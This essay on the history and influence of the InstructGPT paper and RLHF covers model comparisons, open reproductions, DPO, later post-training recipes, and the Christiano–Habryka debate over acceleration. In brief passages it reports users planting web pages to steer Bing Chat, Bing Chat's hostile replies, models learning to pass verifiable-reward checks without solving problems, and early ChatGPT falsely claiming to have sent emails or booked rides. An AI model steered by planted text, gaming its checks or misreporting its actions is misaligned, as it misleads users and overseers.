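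The first test was to classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model got 91.6% right and the newer one 87.2%. The difference of 11 reviews could be partly luck. Without examples, the newer model was more than 30% more accurate than the older one, and about as accurate as the older one had been with examples.

The differences between the two models are roughly what one would expect from training on people's preferences. Both could do the task, but the newer one did what the user wanted with less guidance. It was also much better at writing rhyming poems, and it came closer to iambic pentameter when asked for it, while the older model ignored the meter.

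The newer model also wrote longer summaries, by about 65% across 60 Wikipedia introductions. When asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, up from the older model's 23. Scale AI found the extra detail usually helpful but the summaries wordy. In a sample of 100, Scale AI's human evaluators preferred the newer model's explanations of its classifications about 75% of the time, though some of that preference may be due to length.

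Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. On 21 language-understanding datasets, OpenAI's models didn't improve steadily from one release to the next, particularly after OpenAI introduced reinforcement learning. One developer who had used the API most days for a year saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but a much less obvious one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, called the difference between those last two models "modest" in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

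None of this isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. In the index, OpenAI warned that it generally used the best datasets available when it trained each model, so two models could differ in their data as well as their method. At least eight months separated these two. If the newer model had better data, the comparison would overstate the value of reinforcement learning. But if PPO models wrote some of the responses used to train text-davinci-002, the older model already had some of the benefit, and the comparison would understate it.

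The improvement from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 doesn't isolate the effect of FeedME either, because OpenAI changed the pretrained model at the same time, from GPT-3 to a GPT-3.5 model trained on both text and code. OpenAI didn't use the name GPT-3.5 publicly until it published the index, so developers who noticed the improvement couldn't have known it had two possible causes.

*SuperHF* (2023) comes closer to a controlled experiment. It built its own version of FeedME by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta, on the preferred response from each of 49,516 comparisons. Applying reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model then raised the reward only marginally.

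Here at least the starting model is known. But the results are measured by a reward model's score rather than people's opinion. Picking the better of two responses is also a rougher filter than requiring a rating of 7 out of 7, because the better one may still be poor. A weak result from PPO can also result from bad tuning. The experiment makes it plausible that good supervised data captures most of the gain at this size, but it can't show how much of text-davinci-003's improvement came from PPO.

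Although OpenAI had the code, the labelers and the comparisons, it served customers a FeedME model for ten months after announcing InstructGPT. Its commercial success with instruction following in that period is evidence for human feedback in general, but little evidence for PPO.

### The code outsiders used

TRL, the best-known open library for this kind of training, is older than InstructGPT. Leandro von Werra started it in 2020 to train GPT-2 with PPO. According to its documentation, the structure of its PPO implementation comes from the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues and from OpenAI's code. *SuperHF* used a modified copy of TRL for its reinforcement learning, and a second library, trlX, was initially inspired by TRL. Tools of 2023 can therefore be traced to OpenAI's 2019 release without going through the InstructGPT paper.

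Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, from April 2023, depends on the InstructGPT paper. Microsoft set out to reproduce the paper's three steps at large scale. It included an option to mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning, which it said other open projects usually left out. Its example setup also paired a 13-billion-parameter language model with a 350-million-parameter reward model.

Reproducing OpenAI's results was harder than running a library. When researchers at Hugging Face, the company that maintains TRL, recreated the 2019 project in 2023, they had to substitute similar text for part of OpenAI's original training data, which was no longer usable. They also found that the standard optimizer, the routine that adjusts a model based on its errors, made more aggressive changes early in training in PyTorch than in the older software OpenAI had used. As a result, two programs with the same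 published settings could learn differently.

The 2020 summarizer took longer to reproduce. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* appeared in March 2024, three and a half years after the original, and reproduced its results using OpenAI's public summaries and comparisons and Pythia, a family of open pretrained models. Several of the details the team had to get right concern how a summary ends. Many programs fill out short texts with the same token that marks the end of a text and ignore that token during training, so the model never learns to stop. The team used a separate filler token. During PPO, it also gave a fixed low score to any summary that lacked an end marker, because the reward model's score for an unfinished summary means little.

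These gaps concern the older papers, but InstructGPT, which came without training code, did little to fill them.

### Assistants built in 2023

Few of the open assistants that followed ChatGPT used InstructGPT's whole method. Stanford's Alpaca, released in March 2023, was LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on about 52,000 examples generated by text-davinci-003, with no comparisons or reinforcement learning. Alpaca imitated the outputs of OpenAI's model, which anyone could collect by paying for API calls. For a small team, this was far cheaper than hiring labelers, and it required no knowledge of how OpenAI had trained the model.

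Databricks, a data company, asked its employees to write about 15,000 requests and responses for its Dolly model instead of copying another model's output. It relied directly on the InstructGPT paper for the categories of request, because OpenAI's breakdown of what customers wanted was the obvious guide for a team without customers of its own.

Volunteers for Open Assistant, a project organized by the nonprofit LAION, wrote conversations and ranked the responses. The project's published plan was to follow the three steps of the InstructGPT paper.

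Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, is the most informative case because Meta could afford every part of the procedure and described it at length. Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public FLAN-style data, then found that a smaller set of examples from its own contractors worked notably better, and stopped collecting them at 27,540. This matches what OpenAI found when it compared its own demonstrations with the FLAN data.

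Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its reward models and added public ones, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and WebGPT answers and Anthropic's comparisons of conversations. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) points out that Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and repeated the training over several rounds. In the early rounds, Meta used best-of-n sampling and fine-tuned on the winning responses, which is close to FeedME with a reward model in place of the labeler. It added PPO only in the later stages.

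| Project | Earlier code or data it used | What it took from the InstructGPT paper |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | OpenAI's 2019 code | Nothing at first, since it is older |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | Anthropic's comparisons, among other example data | The three steps and the pretraining mix |
| *The N+ Implementation Details* | OpenAI's 2020 summaries and comparisons | Little, since its target was the 2020 paper |
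| Alpaca | None of these; it used text-davinci-003's responses | Nothing directly |
| Dolly | None of these; employees wrote the data | The categories of request |
| Open Assistant | Mainly its own volunteers' data | The overall plan |
| Llama 2 | FLAN-style data, and comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic | Cited for the reward model's formula |

The last entry shows why citations are a poor guide to where a method came from. Meta's paper cites InstructGPT for the formula for training a reward model on pairs, but Stiennon and colleagues had used the same formula in 2020. Meta also cites that earlier paper for its approach to reinforcement learning, so it would have had the formula without InstructGPT.

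None of these projects could use InstructGPT's data, so they used data from OpenAI's earlier projects, Anthropic and the instruction-tuning groups, or made their own.

### Dropping the reward model

In 2023, a Stanford group led by Rafael Rafailov introduced *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without two of the most troublesome parts of InstructGPT's method, the separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

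The derivation starts from the 2020 reward with its KL penalty. The model that maximizes this reward gives each response y a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), where ρ is the supervised model. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to request x. The formula for training a reward model depends only on the difference between two scores, so c(x) cancels when this expression goes into it:

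loss(π) = −E( log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / ρ(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / ρ(y⁻|x) ) ) )

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the supervised model. It needs two networks instead of PPO's four, and running it is much like running ordinary supervised fine-tuning. DPO uses both formulas OpenAI had published by 2020, but none of InstructGPT's changes to them.

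Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3 in July 2024. According to Lambert and Timbers, it ran six rounds of training. In each round, it trained a reward model, used it to select the best of several responses, fine-tuned Llama 3 on the selected responses and then applied DPO. Meta used the reward model only to filter responses and did no reinforcement learning in which Llama 3 learned from its own attempts as it made them.

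### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning returned with a different source of reward. Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. This last stage needs no human comparisons and has no learned reward model to exploit, although a model may still learn to pass the check without solving the problem.

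DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, relied mainly on this kind of training. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. For R1 itself, it used a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, more supervised fine-tuning on selected responses, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning algorithm was GRPO, which compares several responses to the same request and so doesn't need PPO's value function.

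In June 2026, Lambert and Timbers wrote that the shape of these recipes had "changed more in the last year than in the prior three". The new pattern is to train several specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merge their abilities into one model. Xiaomi introduced it in January with MiMo Flash V2, which used about six specialists. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra later used more than ten.

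The merging step is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, writes its own response to a request, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to those of the relevant specialist. Training minimizes a KL divergence of the same form as InstructGPT's penalty, but uses it to pull the student toward a better model rather than to keep it near its starting point. Lambert and Timbers think developers adopted the method because training one model on mathematics, code and long computer tasks together eventually improves some abilities but weakens others. This is much the same problem as the alignment tax, which PPO-ptx was an early attempt to deal with.

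Not every developer has switched. GLM-5, from February 2026, went through supervised fine-tuning and then three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general use. Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 but combined them through supervised fine-tuning on their responses. The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less, so the survey mostly describes models whose developers released technical reports.

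Of InstructGPT's three steps, supervised fine-tuning is the most widely kept. It comes first in nearly all of these recipes and is often repeated later to consolidate what the model learned through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is also still used, but mostly with algorithms other than PPO and, for reasoning, with automatic checks in place of human preferences. The reward model trained on human comparisons is no longer as central as it was in 2022. Human preferences still matter for responses that no program can check, such as the frog story, and developers can now train on those preferences with DPO. PPO-ptx, the paper's one new algorithm, appears in none of the recipes that Lambert and Timbers outline.

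Advice on the first step has also changed little. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* recommends starting all such training by finding out how far supervised fine-tuning can go, and estimates that a single domain needs 1,000 to 10,000 good examples. OpenAI had used about 13,000 prompts to cover every kind of request its customers made.

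## How much the paper changed: the arguments since 2023

Since early 2023, people have argued over whether RLHF sped up the development of AI, and by how much. They have mostly argued about the whole line of research that led from simulated robots to ChatGPT. The InstructGPT paper was only one part of it, so an answer about the research as a whole doesn't carry over to the paper. At least three different imagined histories are involved:

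- OpenAI sells the instruction-following models but never publishes the paper about them.
- OpenAI publishes none of its work on human feedback, from the 2017 paper on robots and games onward.
- Researchers worried about AI safety never develop RLHF in the first place.

If OpenAI had withheld only the paper, it could still have used the method to build ChatGPT. Outsiders would still have had the 2019 and 2020 papers, WebGPT and the instruction-tuning datasets.

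If OpenAI had published nothing on human feedback, outsiders would have lost much more. Anthropic, DeepMind and the makers of the TRL library all built on OpenAI's earlier papers or code, and without that work their projects might not have appeared when they did. DeepMind would also have had to leave the 2017 paper unpublished, since some of its researchers co-wrote it.

In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about whether and when someone else would have invented RLHF if safety researchers had never worked on it.

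### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and had just published a defense of that work. He argued that training on human judgments becomes more useful as models improve, so companies would have adopted it once it was useful enough. Later in 2023, in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that RLHF was going to happen at some point and that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration".

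Some details of his own account suggest otherwise. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. If he is right, the 2017 paper gave researchers a method and also changed their view of what was practical, and without it they might have waited longer to try.

Christiano's account also suggests that RLHF for text could not have come much earlier than it did. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, built a prototype with an older type of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but the team Geoffrey Irving built at OpenAI didn't complete the first one until 2019. The method needed better language models, which other laboratories were also building.

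Christiano also claimed that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. In his view it succeeded because it was a chat assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3.

Finally, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

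Habryka disagreed with nearly all of this. He believed RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed an obstacle to selling language models. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive or controversial things. He thought such behavior would have been much harder to control in detail by writing supervised examples.

He was wrong that RLHF was the only real difference, because OpenAI had also moved to a better pretrained model, GPT-3.5. His argument about other laboratories is harder to answer. He asked why, if RLHF was so obviously useful, no other laboratory that focused on making AI more capable had set it up between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. The releases were nearly two and a half years apart, rather than the year and a half he stated, which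 makes his point stronger.

DeepMind announced GopherCite and Sparrow in 2022, but Habryka wanted to see teams that owed nothing to Christiano's organizations or opinions, and Irving had brought his experience from OpenAI to both systems. Groups without those ties, including Google's LaMDA team and Böhm and colleagues, had used only parts of the method. On the evidence from before 2023, Habryka's claim holds up if "built it" means using the full procedure on a large language model.

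Someone might still have built it later. Christiano replied that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have worked on it once it did. A commercial laboratory had little reason to hurry in 2019, when language models earned almost nothing.

Christiano's example of someone who would have developed RLHF anyway was John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had created PPO and later led the work on ChatGPT. Schulman confirmed part of this in May 2024, when he told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that he had turned his team toward language models after GPT-3. But he also said the chat project followed from WebGPT, which already used the reward models that OpenAI's safety researchers had developed. His account makes it likely that he would have tried reinforcement learning on language models, though it doesn't show that he would have thought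 of learning the reward from people's comparisons. Habryka added that Schulman cared about safety himself and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it removed a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Habryka also saw a contradiction in how safety researchers defended RLHF. In earlier conversations they had told him the work probably wouldn't happen without them, but now Christiano was saying others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had never expected RLHF to go undiscovered. He had wanted it developed early so that researchers could start on harder problems that build on it.

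This answer is consistent, but it makes the benefit, like the harm, a matter of timing. Christiano conceded that the benefit was smaller than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected some of them, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, to work on much smaller models, and underestimated the size needed by about a factor of 100. Safety researchers could therefore have let others develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

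### How many weeks ChatGPT was worth

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano objected that people credit many things with changing AI investment, including GPT-3, Google's decisions and OpenAI's existence. If each had an effect this large, he argued, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment.

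Habryka then explained his estimate:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 is $200 billion to $500 billion.
2. Investment varies by about 50% between years, or $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, depends on which products succeed.
4. ChatGPT needs to account for only 8% to 20% of this amount to be worth $10 billion.

Much of the disagreement turned out to be about definitions. Christiano hadn't realized how broadly Habryka defined investment, and he was happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised such a large total by 2% to 5%. Another participant thought the total was too high, because $50 billion from each of four big technology companies would be more than most of them earned in profit.

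Christiano and Habryka then estimated how much sooner the new money would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. Christiano estimated that AGI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that much of the money would go directly toward AGI, with perhaps three to five times the effect of ordinary AI investment. He also thought ChatGPT might have made a race between Google and Microsoft much worse.

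These numbers are guesses multiplied by guesses, and the two ranges are only a factor of two apart at their closest. Christiano's lower figure relies on the idea that something else would soon have had the same effect. He told Patel that if ChatGPT hadn't caught the public's attention, there was a reasonable chance that GPT-4 would have.

Both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT. An estimate for RLHF depends on how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF caused. Habryka said at least half, which would make RLHF responsible for four to eight weeks or more. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF, which would put the figure close to zero.

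Almost none of these weeks can be attributed to the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI could use the method without publishing it, and would presumably have released ChatGPT at about the same time without the paper. The paper could have brought AGI closer only by helping other developers, and neither Christiano nor Habryka estimated that effect.

### Bing Chat and the case for imitation

In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search chatbot also known as Sydney, which soon became notorious for hostile replies to some users. Habryka saw it as a test of Christiano's claim about imitation. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained Bing Chat with ordinary supervised learning rather than OpenAI's RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot that no company could profitably sell, while RLHF had produced ChatGPT.

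The modest difference Christiano had cited between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was measured on ordinary tasks. Gwern pointed out that average scores on such tasks are little evidence of how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. Some users were even planting web pages for Bing to find so that they could steer its replies. Another participant suggested that RLHF might help only slightly in producing good responses but much more in preventing bad ones. Preventing bad responses may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

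The main objection to Habryka's argument was that Microsoft might have used poor training data. One participant noted that Bing Chat often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. This suggested that supervised learning on carefully rated responses could do better. Habryka found this plausible but was still somewhat skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Bing Chat with more supervised training alone, it would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

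Schulman's account gives another reason not to read much into Bing Chat. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and he told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions used everything OpenAI had developed for its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning. They were sometimes amazing but sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", so strange behavior doesn't reliably show that a model was trained without reinforcement learning. The Bing Chat episode can't settle how much RLHF matters, because it involves only one chatbot, a guess about its training, and an unknown difference in data.

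The best evidence on imitation comes from Schulman, whom Patel asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have come "decently close", though not by fine-tuning once on responses that people had written. Even excellent human writing is hard for a model to imitate exactly, because the model may not be capable of producing it. His alternative was to have people edit the model's own responses, train the model on the edited versions, and repeat this several times.

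This supports Christiano's view that a good assistant doesn't strictly require reinforcement learning. But Schulman's alternative needs people to correct the model's writing repeatedly, and he said it "looks a bit more like RL". The alternative has more in common with OpenAI's FeedME than with the first step of InstructGPT.

Schulman also said that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. About 30 demonstrations in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things largely fixed the problem, he said, and the fix carried over to other abilities the model lacked.

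Part of ChatGPT's advantage came from the switch to conversations, which wasn't in the InstructGPT paper. Schulman thinks that completing a text helpfully is a poorly defined task, confusing for both the model and labelers. People have a much clearer idea of how a helpful chatbot should behave, so when OpenAI switched to conversations, labelers found it easier to judge responses and the model behaved more consistently. A rival that copied the InstructGPT paper exactly in 2022 would have had to work this out for itself or learn it from Anthropic and Google, which were already training on conversations.

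### Researchers who changed laboratories

Habryka excluded Anthropic because of its staff, and the same question arises for DeepMind. Several people who worked on RLHF moved between the three laboratories before 2022:

| Researcher | Earlier work on human feedback | Move | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2017 paper | OpenAI to Anthropic | Anthropic's assistant |
| Tom Brown | 2017 paper | OpenAI to Anthropic | Anthropic's assistant |
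| Amanda Askell | InstructGPT | OpenAI to Anthropic | Anthropic's assistant |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 paper on GPT-2 | OpenAI to DeepMind | GopherCite and Sparrow |
| Jan Leike | 2017 paper | DeepMind to OpenAI | InstructGPT |

Christiano had considered running the 2017 experiments with computer-generated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. Leike took over Christiano's team in early 2021 and led the InstructGPT project with Ryan Lowe.

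Not everyone who left OpenAI took RLHF to a competitor. Asked in spring 2021 why several people had left at around the same time, Christiano said in *AMA* that he mainly wanted to return to theoretical work. Jacob Hilton, another InstructGPT author, later counted seven people who were on the team behind the 2020 summarization paper when Anthropic's founders left, and none of them was working at Anthropic. Anthropic therefore got people who had supervised, designed or worked alongside the research, but not the team that had trained the summarizer.

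Because of these moves, Anthropic's and DeepMind's work on RLHF is weak evidence that the method was bound to be invented. If safety researchers had never developed it, Amodei, Brown and Irving would have had no experience with it to bring to their new employers. The assistants of 2022 came from one connected group of researchers at three companies, so they were not three independent inventions.

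But the same moves are good evidence that withholding the InstructGPT paper would not have kept RLHF inside OpenAI. By 2021 both competitors employed people who had helped develop RLHF and knew from experience that it worked on language models, so they could have continued the work without any further publications from OpenAI.

Information was also still moving between the companies, so each knew something of the other's work before publication. In the paper's acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Ben Mann and Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote Anthropic's April paper, for feedback they gave before the public could read about InstructGPT in full. Leike and Jeff Wu of OpenAI also commented on Anthropic's drafts.

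This kind of exchange helps only people in the group. A university laboratory, a start-up or a company like Meta could not count on hiring someone from the 2017 project or receiving a draft. A published paper was their main way to learn the method, so they would have lost the most without it.

### Counting the delay

We can estimate how long outside readers would have waited without the InstructGPT paper by looking at what was published next. This works only if we suppose that OpenAI withheld that paper and nothing else, because the other projects were already under way at the time.

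The starting date depends on how much OpenAI would have kept secret. If it had still made its announcement on 27 January 2022, outsiders would have learned the three steps on time and missed only the details and results published on 4 March. If it had sold the models without describing the method, they would have had to wait for the three steps too.

| Next publication | Date in 2022 | Days after the InstructGPT paper | Days after the announcement |
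|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | 16 March | 12 | 48 |
| Anthropic's assistant | 12 April | 39 | 75 |
| Sparrow | 22 September | 202 | 238 |

GopherCite came out before Anthropic's paper, but Anthropic's paper is the best substitute for InstructGPT because it also describes a general assistant. By this measure, without InstructGPT, public evidence that RLHF can produce a general assistant would have come 39 days later, or 75 days later counting from InstructGPT's announcement.

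These figures assume that Anthropic would have published on the same day. Suppose instead that there is a probability p that it would have, and that otherwise outsiders would have had to wait for Sparrow. Counting from the InstructGPT paper, the expected delay in days is

delay = 39p + 202(1 − p)

The expected delay is about 55 days if p is 90%, 88 days if p is 70%, and 120 days if p is 50%. Counting from the announcement adds 36 days to each figure. The result depends heavily on how confident one is about Anthropic, because a small chance of waiting until September adds more to the delay than an error of a few weeks in the April date would.

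A delay of one to four months would probably have made little difference to the open projects of 2023. Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat a year after Anthropic's paper, and its developers would still have had that paper, Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's earlier work. They might have built something closer to Anthropic's version, without mixing in pretraining text.

The calculation also treats Anthropic's paper as a full replacement for the InstructGPT paper, although Anthropic's paper had no evidence from customers' requests. Outsiders would have waited much longer for that evidence, and we can't work out how long from the dates of the other papers.

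### Why the dates are not clean estimates

Anthropic's paper might have looked different, or come out at a different time, without InstructGPT. Bai and colleagues had clearly read InstructGPT closely before they finished. They compared their method with InstructGPT's and tested their assistant on the prompts OpenAI had published, generating 17 responses to each and printing the one their reward model ranked in the middle.

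It is hard to tell which way this biases the estimate. Without InstructGPT, Anthropic would have had less to compare itself with and might have finished slightly sooner. But Anthropic would also have been the first to show publicly that RLHF can produce a general assistant. A company that worries about speeding up AI may find it easier to publish a method after a competitor has described it. If OpenAI's paper removed that worry, the true delay would have been longer than 39 days.

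Anthropic's own statements make a long delay seem less likely. Bai and colleagues argue that safety research will be almost impossible to check if knowledge about aligning advanced systems stays within separate organizations. A company that believed this would have had a strong reason to publish anyway.

Sparrow is even less reliable evidence, because DeepMind's researchers had months to read both InstructGPT and Anthropic's paper. Without those papers, they might have designed Sparrow differently or taken longer. GopherCite was under way before the announcement, so it offers the clearest comparison, but it is also the narrowest of the three systems.

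We also can't tell from the dates how long researchers might overlook something already possible. *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview he gave in December 2025, quotes him as saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. Nobody did, which is a good reason to doubt that others would have invented RLHF quickly if safety researchers had never worked on it. This delay matters much less for the InstructGPT paper, because by March 2022 Anthropic had already collected its comparisons and was training its assistant.
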